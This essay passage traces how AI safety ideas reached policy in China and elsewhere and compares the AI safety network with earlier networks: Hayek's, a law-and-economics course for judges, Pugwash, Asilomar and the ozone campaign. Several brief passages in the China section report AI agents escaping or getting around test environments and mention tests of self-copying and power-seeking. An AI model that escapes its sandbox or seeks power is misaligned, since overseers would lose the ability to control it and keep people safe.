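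Overton counts think-tank reports as policy documents, which could inflate the network's score. If a researcher at one of the network's institutes cites a colleague at another, the colleague's paper gains a policy citation even if no official has read either text. Overton would also miss some of the best-documented influence, because it left no citations. Biden's executive order has no footnote to RAND's drafting work for the White House, and California copied twelve words from the order without a footnote.

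The software also works best on Western reference styles and tends to miss works without a DOI, the permanent identifier that journals assign to articles, such as forum posts and many think-tank papers. English-language documents make up 67% of the collection and supply 83% of the scholarly references, while Asia, Africa and Latin America are underrepresented. Overton calls citations "one narrow measure" of how policymakers use evidence.

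Reputation also affects the counts. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows* (2025) covers 230,737 papers cited by intergovernmental organisations between 2015 and 2023. An author's earlier policy citations strongly predicted later ones. A high score for someone like Yoshua Bengio could therefore partly reflect his fame before he turned to safety.

Nobody appears to have published an Overton count for AI safety research. A useful count would have to separate governments from think tanks and compare AI safety with other fields. Murat and colleagues cite an earlier study, based on a different database, which found that policy documents had cited only about 1.1% of 12.3 million papers, so even a small share of AI safety papers could be above average.

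Politicians' public statements are a cruder measure. An undated forum post, *The current bottleneck is political will not research*, counts 40 members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, and puts only about three of them at a more advanced stage of engagement. The count was made by an advocate, and a politician can discuss an idea in order to reject it.

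### China

China is the hardest test of how far these ideas travel, because it has leading AI developers and a government with little reason to defer to Western researchers. Official Chinese documents now describe some of the same dangers:

- On 9 September 2024 the standards committee TC260 published its first AI Safety Governance Framework, which included frontier risks, as Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #17* reported. The committee would not rule out that a future AI might acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a Reuters report from September 2026.
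- In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang told the Davos meeting that unchecked competition in AI was a "gray rhino", a likely danger that people neglect. He compared safety to the brakes that allow a car to go fast (*AI Safety in China #19*).
- In September 2025 the second framework added a principle of "preventing loss of control".
- In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control".
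- In September 2026 the preface to TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warned that AI was beginning to improve itself, and that its speed and direction might exceed what people can foresee or control.

The network has contacts who could have passed these ideas on. Concordia AI, a research group in Beijing and Singapore, tests models and runs a safety forum at China's largest AI conference. Its *AI Safety in China* reports that the 2026 forum featured both Bengio and Zhou Bowen. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhou heads the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and is among the Chinese scientists most vocal about safety.

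Senior scientists from both sides also meet at the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants including Bengio, Stuart Russell and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao agreed on "red lines" for AI. One was that no system should copy or improve itself without human approval, and another was that no system should seek undue power. Six months later, TC260 published its first framework, which included a similar scenario.

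The general principle that AI should stay under human control was Chinese government policy before these meetings began. A government committee's ethical norms already required it in September 2021, before ChatGPT. The ruling party insists on controlling information and technology, so it had little need for foreign researchers to suggest the principle.

The scenario of an AI that copies itself and seeks power is more distinctive, and foreign influence is more plausible here. But by 2024 anyone could read about ARC Evals' test of whether GPT-4 could copy itself, and Chinese scientists were also working on the subject. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), which Concordia published that May, counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety. In some, researchers tested models for "power-seeking" and "self-awareness", and both ideas appeared in the government framework four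 months later. The scenario therefore most likely reached the committee from the international research literature, by way of Chinese laboratories. No public document identifies who proposed the passage, so the dialogues' contribution is unproven.

Recent incidents are another obvious cause of later texts. On 1 September 2026 a senior official at China's internet regulator warned about models that escape their test environments and attack real systems, according to The Standard's version of the Reuters report. OpenAI's agents had done that in July, and in August Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model, got around a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

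Similar language has not led to similar priorities. The frameworks are guidance, though the Carnegie Endowment (2025) thinks they may preview future standards and perhaps regulations. The third framework still lists innovation and development as the first priority. Late in 2025, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that a very general AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it considered a loss of control unlikely soon (*AI Safety in China #24*).

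A separate Carnegie Endowment report (2025) describes China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, which opened in February 2025. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety". The Chinese word for safety, *anquan*, also means security, which for the state includes political security. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) warns that parts of this official view are unsafe by the standards of freer societies. For example, Chinese officials could consider a model safer because it reliably censors criticism of the Party, while EU officials could consider it less safe.

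Influence over decisions is harder to find. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argues that much of the academic debate has had limited effect on Chinese policy. China has not proposed outside monitors inside AI companies, and many of its developers publish their models' weights, so a rule against stealing them would serve little purpose. CNA reports that when Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, China Daily described it as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance. China's foreign ministry, quoted in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), wants the United Nations to have the main role in governing AI.

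Technical safeguards for AI agents are the idea with the best prospects in China. The government has started drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, says would be the first of its kind in the world. A May 2026 rule already requires developers to improve how they detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour. If the standard is strict, China could have binding rules on runaway agents before the United States does.

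### Outside the main AI powers

The network reaches fewer places than it aims to. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is one of its largest institutes, and nearly all the policy work described in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) was with Britain, the European Union, the United States and AI companies. GovAI also lent staff to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and took part in the international AI summits.

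South Korea is one exception to this pattern. Its AI Basic Act, in effect since January 2026, places safety duties on systems above a compute threshold. Kenya and Singapore belong to the international network of safety institutes, but membership does not commit them to any particular law.

Many other governments have different concerns about AI. Most have no company that could train a frontier model, so a law on such training would regulate nobody there, while access to computing power and the effect on jobs matter immediately. The summit series moved towards these concerns after Bletchley and Seoul, with France's "AI Action Summit" in February 2025 and India's "AI Impact Summit" a year later. CSIS reports that the agenda shifted from safety towards investment, adoption and national control of the technology. The forum post on Congress includes a guess that at least a third of the policymakers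 its writer has met at international meetings fall below the lowest level on the post's scale of awareness.

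## Earlier networks of economists and lawyers

The economist Friedrich Hayek and his allies first met in 1947 and waited 32 years for a government that shared their views. Ideas about AI have reached policy much faster. Like the AI safety networks, Hayek's began with a small group of academics, rich donors and an unpopular idea, and at least one effective altruist has studied it for lessons. Lawyers who shared the network's economic views later ran a course for American judges, and the evidence of that course's influence is better than any available for AI.

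### The Mont Pelerin Society

Hayek, an Austrian who taught at the London School of Economics (LSE), published *The Road to Serfdom* in 1944. He argued that central economic planning ends in tyranny even when the planners mean well. A shortened version in *Reader's Digest* the next year gave him a mass audience, but few economists or officials agreed with him. The Great Depression had badly damaged people's faith in free markets.

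In April 1947, Hayek invited 36 scholars, mostly economists, to Mont Pèlerin in Switzerland, as Vaughan recounts in *What the EA community can learn from the rise of the neoliberals*, a 2016 essay for effective altruists. A 1938 conference in Paris had already tried to design a new liberalism, and a participant there had coined the word "neoliberal", but war broke out the following year. The 1947 group agreed to keep meeting as the Mont Pelerin Society.

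The Society held its discussions in private, took no positions on policy and did no public relations. Members disagreed a great deal about how much the state should do, and they needed privacy to argue about it without press coverage. Milton Friedman, then a young economist at Chicago, later recalled that Ludwig von Mises walked out of one session after calling the others socialists.

Other organisations took the ideas to the public. Antony Fisher, a former fighter pilot, read the *Reader's Digest* version of Hayek's *The Road to Serfdom* and asked Hayek whether he should enter politics. Hayek advised against it, saying that politicians follow prevailing opinion and that Fisher should first reach the teachers and writers who shape it. Fisher made his money by bringing factory farming of chickens to Britain. In 1955 he founded the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a London think tank that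 applied free-market economics to current problems in short publications.

Ralph Harris, who ran the IEA from 1957, remembered its staff as a "scorned, dismissed, heretical minority". Thirty years later the institute had 250 corporate supporters and had published more than 500 authors. Fisher also set up a foundation that created 36 similar institutes in 18 countries. Vaughan puts the number of such think tanks today at close to 400.

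Margaret Thatcher became Britain's prime minister in 1979, and Americans elected Ronald Reagan the next year. Both cut taxes and regulation, and Thatcher sold state-owned companies. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, had a book of about 2,000 proposals ready for Reagan's staff. It later claimed that the administration had carried out or started on roughly 60% of them within a year.

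### Secondhand dealers and crises

In his 1949 essay *The Intellectuals and Socialism*, Hayek explained why he had steered Fisher away from politics. He argued that a few original thinkers develop an idea and "secondhand dealers in ideas" pass it on. These dealers include journalists, teachers, clergy, novelists and cartoonists, as well as scientists and doctors when they talk about subjects outside their fields. They need no special knowledge, only a job or habits that let them hear new ideas before their audience does.

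Everyone depends on secondhand dealers in ideas for most of what they know, so Hayek thought that once these dealers were convinced, the rest of society would follow almost automatically. He believed that socialists had won this way, while conservatives wasted their efforts trying to persuade voters directly. The IEA (2016) publishes Hayek's essay and *The Road to Serfdom* together, with an introduction about the secondhand dealers.

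Hayek also thought that ideas gain power by being general, abstract and even vague, because the "second-hand dealers in ideas" who spread them choose those that fit their existing picture of the world. A technical rule, such as a threshold of 10^26 computing operations, can't spread through sermons and novels the way "planning is better than chaos" can. Hayek believed that a scholar who takes a job running an institute or foundation soon stops being an expert and starts judging every issue by the general ideas in fashion. Many leaders of the AI safety network have moved from scholarship to running such organizations.

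Milton Friedman wrote in his preface to the 1982 edition of *Capitalism and Freedom* that only a crisis produces real change, and that when one comes, "the actions that are taken depend on the ideas that are lying around". *Milton Friedman on the import of crises* (2023) reproduces the passage. He thought people like him should develop alternatives to existing policies and keep them available until a crisis came. This is close to the policy window that Kingdon described in 1984.

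Friedman also ignored Hayek's division of labour by doing original work, which won him a Nobel Prize in 1976, and promoting the ideas himself. In a paper for the Hoover Institution, Peter Boettke mentions Friedman's international bestseller, his *Newsweek* column and his many television and radio appearances.

Floating exchange rates are an example of a policy idea that was available before governments adopted it. Under the Bretton Woods agreement of 1944, countries fixed their currencies to the dollar, and the United States exchanged dollars for gold at a set price. In 1953 Friedman proposed that currencies should float instead. The United States stopped the exchange for gold in 1971 as its debts and foreign deficits grew, and by 1973 the main currencies were floating. The Treasury secretary in 1973 was George Shultz, who had worked with Friedman at Chicago. Friedman therefore knew someone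 who could act on his proposal, but governments had also run out of ways to defend the fixed rates and might have floated their currencies without having read him.

### The dispute over cause

Members and supporters wrote much of the network's history. Max Hartwell, a past president of the Mont Pelerin Society, wrote the fullest account of the Society's first half century, and its secretary wrote a shorter one, the IEA's *Scaling the Heights* (2022). Fisher's foundation, the Atlas Network, has claimed that without him there would have been no Thatcher, quite possibly no Reagan, and in the end no economic collapse of the Soviet Union.

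Independent historians also credit the network, though more modestly. Richard Cockett's 1994 book *Thinking the Unthinkable* followed the British think tanks over several decades and treated them as an important cause of the change in Conservative policy. Vaughan quotes a well-known story about a party meeting in the late 1970s. Thatcher interrupted a colleague who was recommending a middle way, took Hayek's *The Constitution of Liberty* from her briefcase and told the room that this was what they believed. The story shows that the book had reached her, but not that it shaped her views, because politicians also cite books that confirm what they already think.

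Sceptics put more weight on inflation. The economic theory that governments relied on after the war implied that inflation and unemployment move in opposite directions. In the 1970s both rose, and voters and officials lost confidence in the people in charge. Vaughan also quotes the historian Daniel Stedman Jones, who gives the most crucial roles to "luck, opportunism, and a set of contingent circumstances". For instance, Labour might have recovered if the moderate Denis Healey had led it, or if Britain had not fought the Falklands War.

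The sceptics' strongest evidence is that left-of-centre governments had begun to change course before Thatcher and Reagan won. In 1976 James Callaghan, a Labour prime minister, told his party that a government could no longer spend its way out of a recession. Jimmy Carter, a Democrat, deregulated the airlines and in 1979 appointed Paul Volcker to run the Federal Reserve. Volcker restricted the money supply, and inflation fell from a peak of 14.8% in March 1980 to under 3% in 1983.

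Neither Callaghan nor Carter belonged to Hayek's network, though its ideas may have reached them indirectly. Callaghan's son-in-law Peter Jay, the economics editor of *The Times*, drafted that passage of the speech. Jay was an early British convert to Friedman's view of inflation and the kind of secondhand dealer in ideas Hayek had in mind.

Another objection, made by the Marxist geographer David Harvey, is that business elites used free-market ideas to win back power they had lost after the war. Business certainly helped fund these ideas. An outside foundation paid Hayek's salary when he moved to Chicago in 1950, and American companies that hated the New Deal paid for professorships and students. The Chicago economists came to see monopolies as fairly harmless and trade unions as a threat, views that suited the donors.

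Harvey can also explain why governments that advocated free markets kept rescuing banks, which a strict follower of Hayek would have let fail. But companies had wanted lower taxes and weaker unions since the 1930s, so their interests alone don't explain why policy changed around 1980.

Inflation best explains when the change happened. The network's influence is easier to see in the policies chosen, since Thatcher's government sold its telephone company, which it didn't need to do just to lower inflation.

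Chile is the most direct case and the most damaging. Before the 1973 coup, economists who had trained at Chicago wrote an economic plan so thick that it became known as "the Brick". General Pinochet's regime later adopted much of it. The plan's text and its writers are known, and runaway inflation had caused a crisis. But Pinochet was a dictator whose regime killed and imprisoned its opponents, so nobody could vote the plan down. Vaughan calls the damage to the movement's reputation incalculable.

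### Economics lessons for judges

A course for American judges came closer to an experiment than the events of the 1970s did. Henry Manne, a law professor, wanted courts to think about the economic effects of legal rules. Under an economic test of negligence, for example, a company should take a precaution if it costs less than the expected harm it would prevent, which is the size of the loss multiplied by its probability.

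In 1976 Manne's Law and Economics Center opened the Economics Institute for Federal Judges. Judges attended demanding classes at a beachside hotel for two or three weeks. The centre covered their expenses and invited their families. The teachers included Friedman and liberals such as Paul Samuelson, but one regular instructor said that Manne kept the liberals to harmless subjects. Samuelson often lectured on personal investment, and Orley Ashenfelter explained how to predict the price of wine from the weather.

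Companies and conservative foundations paid for the course. Manne once asked eleven large corporations for $10,000 each in an appeal that stressed antitrust law, and all eleven paid. In 1980 the *Washington Post* pointed out that the donors nearly always had a case before some federal judge. Judges liked the course. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, and Ruth Bader Ginsburg, later a liberal Supreme Court justice, praised it warmly.

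*Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu, 2024; published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026) measured how the judges' decisions changed after they took the course. It compared judges who took the course in different years, because judges who attended already differed from those who never did.

Suppose that judge A attended in 1980 and judge B, on the same court, in 1984. If A's votes changed more than B's between 1980 and 1984, the course may be the reason. Courts assign most cases at random, so A was probably not just getting different cases. The course also took judges in order of application and was often full, so the exact year depended partly on luck. In simplified form, the model is:

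decision = judge effect + court-year effect + γ × attended + error

"Attended" is 1 after the judge has taken the course and 0 before. The judge effect removes each judge's permanent leanings, and the court-year effect removes whatever influenced the whole court that year. With these removed, γ is the average change after the course.

The researchers had data on about 200,000 appeal cases from 1970 to 2005 and a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. Their main estimates use far fewer because they cover only judges who attended the course, in the years around it. The ranges in the table are calculated from the study's standard errors.

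| Outcome | Change after the course | 95% range | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic language in written opinions | +0.36 standard deviations | 0.10 to 0.61 | 5,267 |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | +16 percentage points | 3 to 29 | 2,639 |
| Conservative votes in economics cases | +30 percentage points | 5 to 56 | 800 |
| Prison instead of a lighter sentence | +6 percentage points | 1 to 12 | 70,784 |
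| Length of prison sentence | +20% | 0 to 43% | 70,448 |

The prison result is surprising because the course hardly dealt with criminal law. Judges may have picked up the general idea that harsher penalties deter crime and applied it themselves. The increase was 8 points for crimes unrelated to drugs, but smaller and statistically uncertain for drug crimes, perhaps because Friedman used to open his lectures with the case for legalising drugs.

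The result on agencies matters most for policy, but in three of four versions of the analysis, judges were already turning against the agencies in the three years before they took the course. Some may have signed up because their views were changing. The earlier trend disappears under some reasonable adjustments, but Ash and colleagues admit that they can't rule this explanation out. The findings on language and agencies also depend on giving every judge equal weight in each year, and they don't hold if every case counts equally.

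The design can't show how the course would have affected judges who never attended. It also can't measure lasting effects well, because the judges in the comparison group soon took the course themselves.

Ash and colleagues suggest that the course could account for 10% of the rise in judges' conservative voting from the mid-1970s to the early 2000s. They assume that it raised conservative voting by 5 points among the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 2 points of a 20-point rise. The 5 points is their most cautious estimate, but its 95% range runs from about −9 to +19, so the true share could be zero.

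Ash and colleagues' claims have become more modest over time. In a draft dated March 2019, they reported that economic ideas spread widely to judges who had no training themselves but had sat with a trained colleague. The later manuscript found little evidence of this. The abstract of one of their working papers also listed softer antitrust enforcement among the effects, but the published abstract omits it. Manne had pitched antitrust to his donors, but the researchers had only about 100 antitrust cases to analyse.

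Even with these problems, the study is stronger evidence than any that exists for the AI safety network's programmes, because nobody has compared offices' decisions before and after a fellow arrived. *As If the Last 30 Years Never Happened*, an LPE Project piece by researchers who worked on the study, argues that training judges did more for the movement than its famous scholars did.

Judges are an unusually good audience, though, because they serve for life, decide cases on many subjects they don't know well, and can't be punished by party leaders. Members of Congress still have to win the next election, even if a lecture on AI persuades them.

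### The Fabian route

The Fabian Society, which British socialists founded in 1884, took the political route that Hayek advised Fisher against. Its members wrote factual pamphlets and tried to convert whoever held office, a method they called permeation. Two early leaders, Sidney Webb and Sydney Olivier, worked as clerks in the Colonial Office. Webb and his wife Beatrice helped found the LSE, where Hayek later wrote his attack on planning.

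The Fabian Society was one of several groups that created the Labour Party in 1900, and Sidney Webb drafted much of the party's 1918 constitution. Labour first won a majority in 1945, 61 years after the society began, under Clement Attlee, a Fabian. Permeation had produced smaller results before then. Vaughan thinks the Fabians lost their intellectual independence by tying themselves to one party.

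The AI safety network places fellows in Senate offices and funds political campaigns, which makes it more like the Fabians than Hayek's network. It has avoided tying itself to one party, but after the 2026 midterms most of its allies in Congress are Democrats.

### Vaughan's advice to effective altruists

Vaughan did not endorse neoliberal policies, and he warned that successful movements rewrite their own history. He drew three main lessons for effective altruists. They should value academic influence as well as money, recruits and attention. They should be willing to describe the better world they want, as Hayek had urged liberals to do. He also wanted them to develop intellectual talent for its own sake, because he thought they had mostly looked for people existing effective altruist organisations might hire.

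Vaughan's warnings take up nearly as much of the essay. He stressed the role of luck and the danger that rich supporters would steer the movement to serve their own interests. He also warned that a utopian story can make its believers immune to evidence. John Blundell, who led the IEA, wrote that he would favour freedom even if socialism made people richer. Vaughan thought this kind of faith might have encouraged the financial deregulation that preceded the 2008 crash, though he doubted that any one set of policies could explain the crash.

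The AI safety network did not follow this advice closely. Its training programmes still select participants largely for existing employers, and much of its research still takes place outside universities. Its public campaigns focus more on avoiding catastrophe than on describing a desirable future. The essay is therefore poor evidence that effective altruists have carried out a plan copied from Hayek, but it does show that some of them were thinking about political influence several years before the first fellowships.

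### How the AI safety network differs

Hayek could recommend patience because he expected the argument to last for generations. Someone who thinks that dangerous AI may arrive within a few years can't wait for today's students to become ministers, so it is reasonable to take a finished proposal straight to officials. But officials who adopt a rule quickly may not share the beliefs behind it. Biden's AI order, for example, did not outlast his presidency. By contrast, Labour kept most of Thatcher's reforms when it returned to power in 1997, because by then many of its leaders accepted her case for markets.

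The two networks also have different relations with industry. Hayek's donors paid for arguments that would free them from taxes, unions and regulators, while the AI safety network asks for new duties on an industry that may soon be one of its main sources of money. The bank rescues are a reason to worry about this, because they show that a movement can argue sincerely for strict principles while governments apply them leniently to its richest supporters. The same could happen with AI safety rules if regulators enforce them against newcomers but make exceptions for the leading labs.

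Finally, Hayek and his allies promoted an ideology, though they also made specific proposals such as floating exchange rates, while the AI safety network has had most of its success with specific safeguards. An ideology can survive the failure of any one policy. Thatcher's government set targets for the money supply, kept missing them and dropped them in the mid-1980s, but it went on selling state companies. If compute thresholds stop being a good measure of danger, the network has no comparable set of beliefs that politicians could use to work out a replacement themselves. Its members disagree about whether to build the most powerful models carefully or to ban them.

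A specific safeguard has a different advantage in that a politician can accept it while rejecting its proponents' other ideas. Adopting Hayek's programme required believing in markets, but the Trump administration can attack effective altruism and still test models for dangerous capabilities.

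## Earlier networks of scientists: nuclear arms, genetics and the ozone layer

Scientists who worried about nuclear weapons, genetic engineering and the ozone layer wanted new limits on a technology, as the AI safety network does, whereas Hayek's network mostly wanted governments to do less. The scientists got some of these limits within 2 to 15 years. Their influence is clearest in genetics and most disputed in nuclear arms.

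### The case against missile defence

In 1955 the philosopher Bertrand Russell and Albert Einstein called for an end to the nuclear arms race. Two years later the businessman Cyrus Eaton paid for scientists from both sides of the Cold War to meet in Pugwash, a village in Canada, and the Pugwash conferences became regular events. Before the conferences, according to Rani's *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, Soviet and American scientists had almost no chance to discuss nuclear strategy with each other.

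The Americans' most important argument at these meetings had come from a community of scientists and strategists in the United States who worked out the theory of nuclear arms control. Adler (1992) describes this community in *The emergence of cooperation*. Around 1960 Harvard and MIT ran a seminar on the subject whose participants included the economist Thomas Schelling, Henry Kissinger and Jerome Wiesner, later President Kennedy's science adviser. Wiesner had worked on a government study of nuclear defence and concluded that no American effort could prevent an enormous loss of life as long as the Soviet Union tried to match it.

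The group had two objections to anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), which shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 warheads and build a defence that can stop 200.

- **Arms race:** The cheapest answer to the other side's defence is to build 200 more warheads. Both countries then have more weapons and are no safer.
- **Crisis:** A surprise attack might destroy 800 of a country's warheads. Without defences, the remaining 200 could still devastate the attacker, which is a good reason not to attack. With defences, the attacker could stop all 200, so in a crisis each side would be tempted to strike first.

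This was unfamiliar to many Soviet scientists, whose own military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. The head of the Soviet Pugwash delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964. Two Americans met him before and after a series of smaller meetings that year and found him more sympathetic afterwards. *Arms Control Physics* (von Hippel, 1989) says that the Americans also argued more simply in 1964 that ABMs would not work against a determined opponent.

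Soviet leaders took longer to persuade. In June 1967 the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, made the case against ABMs to Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin, who replied that defence was moral and attack was not. At a Pugwash conference that year, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limits while a Soviet military official opposed them. In December, Soviet officials attended a meeting of a smaller Soviet-American study group that had grown out of Pugwash.

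In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the ABM Treaty, which prohibited each from building a missile defence of its whole country. It allowed each country two small defensive sites, a limit they reduced to one in 1974.

### Why did Soviet leaders agree?

Adler gives most of the credit to the American group, because the US government adopted its ideas as the basis for negotiations, and the ideas then spread to the Soviet Union. Evangelista, in *Unarmed Forces*, concentrates on the Soviet scientists who passed the ideas on. Rani tested his account claim by claim. She found strong evidence that the meetings changed scientists' minds, but only weak evidence that those scientists changed their government's policy. They had good connections to the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, but there is very little evidence of what they told him.

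A September 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, does credit Pugwash directly. In a passage quoted in Evangelista (2023), *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, he listed the ABM Treaty among six agreements that he said had resulted from Pugwash proposals. But he was summing up the movement's first 15 years for the leadership of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, to which he belonged, so he had an obvious reason to be generous about its influence.

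The rival explanation is that the treaty suited Soviet leaders anyway. By about 1970 they had caught up with the United States in long-range missiles, so they could negotiate as equals. The arms race was also a heavier burden on their smaller economy. Evangelista accepts that both parity and cost mattered. Brezhnev also wanted an arms control success. His engineers had struggled to build a defence that worked, and if he already thought ABMs were useless, he gave up almost nothing by limiting them.

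Rani thinks this is about as likely as Evangelista's account, in which leaders still had hopes for the technology and would not have given it up without the scientists' warnings. She still calls the case a "big win" for unofficial diplomacy, which is a generous description given that she considers the odds close to even.

American leaders also had political reasons to sign. People who lived near planned missile sites had protested, and in August 1969 President Nixon's ABM programme survived only because the Senate tied on an amendment to stop it. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the treaty's supporters managed to serve disarmament, stability and military advantage at once. Someone could therefore support the treaty without accepting Schelling's theory. Soviet officials probably understood the American proposal so well because of the scientists, but it is much less certain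 that Brezhnev accepted it because of them.

The agreement lasted 30 years, though it faced challenges. In 1983 President Reagan announced a plan for a national missile shield, the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet scientists advised their government to develop cheaper countermeasures instead of copying it, according to Physics Today's *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War*. The historian James Cameron recounts that by 1985 Schelling thought arms control had "gone off the tracks".

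The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and the arms race that the theory predicted did not follow at once. CSBA's *Future of Arms Control In Its Past* points out that in the same year the United States and Russia quickly agreed to cut their arsenals to between 1,700 and 2,200 warheads each. But the missile defence America planned was small, and in 2018 President Putin presented new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to it. In 2025 President Trump ordered work on another national missile defence system.

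### Genetics: the pause and the 1975 meeting

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in rodents, and colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so Berg postponed the experiment. By 1973 other researchers in California had found an easy way to join DNA from different species and copy this "recombinant" DNA in bacteria, which meant that many laboratories would soon be able to do similar work.

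In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics or DNA from animal viruses. The letter also called for an international meeting and asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider guidelines. Researchers are generally thought to have respected the pause.

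About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. They replaced the pause with a sliding scale on which riskier experiments needed stronger containment. Containment could be physical, such as sealed cabinets, or biological, using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. They also agreed that nobody should do the most dangerous experiments yet. A committee that NIH had set up after the letter met the day after the conference ended. In June 1976 NIH issued guidelines on the same pattern, and researchers had to follow them to keep their grants.

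This is the clearest case of influence among these networks. The scientists named the dangerous experiments before any politician or campaign group did, and they took their proposal to NIH themselves. NIH might have written safety rules eventually, but without the letter it would have had little reason to do so in 1976. The scientists also had an easier task than most, because they only had to persuade an agency run largely by other scientists. When Congress considered turning the rules into law in 1977, many biologists lobbied against it and the bills failed.

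It is harder to say whether the rules prevented any harm. NIH began to relax them within three years, after many experiments and no known accident. Either the precautions worked or, as many biologists came to believe, the danger had been small from the start.

Critics objected to who had made the decision. Senator Edward Kennedy complained in 1975 that scientists alone had imposed the pause and lifted it. Journalists and a few lawyers attended Asilomar, but nobody represented laboratory workers or people who lived near the laboratories. The organisers also kept biological weapons and the alteration of human genes off the agenda. That made it easier to agree on laboratory safety, but it left out what may have been the greater danger. The Soviet Union, which had scientists at the meeting, was then starting a secret programme to use genetic engineering in weapons.

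The need to reach agreement is a plausible reason for leaving weapons out of the discussions at Asilomar, but a less plausible reason for excluding the public. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of residents to study them. The residents let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards. Britain put trade unionists and representatives of the public on its national advisory group, and research continued there too.

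### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were popular in spray cans and refrigerators because they don't burn or poison anyone. In June 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, warned that these gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone, the gas that protects life from much of that light:

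Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom (Cl) is free again at the end, so it can repeat the process and destroy around 100,000 ozone molecules.

Some companies and governments reacted quickly. Johnson Wax, a large maker of spray cans, gave up CFCs within about a year, and the United States banned them in non-essential sprays in 1978. But *Stratospheric Ozone Layer Depletion* reports that DuPont, the largest producer, refused to admit there was a problem. The science also seemed to become less alarming. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1984 it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4%.

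In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that spring ozone above their station had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. No model had predicted this "hole". Governments had signed the Vienna Convention two months earlier, but it required no cuts in CFCs. In September 1987 two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol and agreed to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.

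Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, gives a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials a primary role. They gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped to write the policies. This account is somewhat circular. *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of the people Haas had in mind, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman but also Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators. A network that includes the lead negotiator is bound to have influenced the negotiations. A more useful question is whether the scientists persuaded people like Benedick, who began as a diplomat.

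Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, puts more emphasis on companies. He argues that ozone depletion was unusually easy to solve with new technology, which gave the firms that controlled it a central role. He accepts that regulation also pushed companies to innovate, but thinks the usual account pays too little attention to what companies wanted and what they were able to do.

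DuPont's behaviour supports both accounts. It cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely, and resumed it in 1986, after the discovery of the ozone hole. It also endorsed international limits that year. New evidence had made regulation likely again, as Haas would expect. But the American spray-can ban had hurt DuPont while its European competitors kept selling CFCs, so a worldwide limit would remove their advantage and create a market for more expensive substitutes. DuPont did not promise to stop making CFCs altogether until March 1988, days after a NASA-led panel found that ozone was also declining over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

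The evidence that scientists influenced the outcome is stronger here than for the ABM Treaty. CFCs are harmless at ground level, so without Molina and Rowland neither voters nor companies would have had any reason to give them up. The availability of substitutes explains better than the scientists' work why governments could go from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out in rich countries by 1996. Some substitutes turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to reduce those too, as a timeline by Bass Connections shows.

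### AI researchers return to Asilomar

AI researchers have copied the 1975 meeting at least twice. In 2009 Eric Horvitz, then president of the main association of AI researchers, held a meeting at Asilomar about the long-term effects of AI. He chose the site to recall the geneticists' meeting. The Future of Life Institute held another meeting there in January 2017. Its guests voted on draft principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of guests supported. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the list, and California's legislature endorsed it in 2018. Belfield counts more than a dozen later sets of AI principles from other groups.

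The 2017 meeting was held at the same place as the 1975 one but lacked its most useful features. Berg's colleagues left with rules for particular experiments, and NIH could withhold money from anyone who ignored them. One of the AI principles was that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, but it didn't define what counted as cutting corners, and nobody was responsible for checking whether developers followed it.

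The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which quoted the Asilomar principles, was closer to Berg's 1974 letter because it asked for a specific pause. But Berg and his co-signers were giving up experiments that they and their friends wanted to do, while most of the 2023 signers were asking other people to stop.

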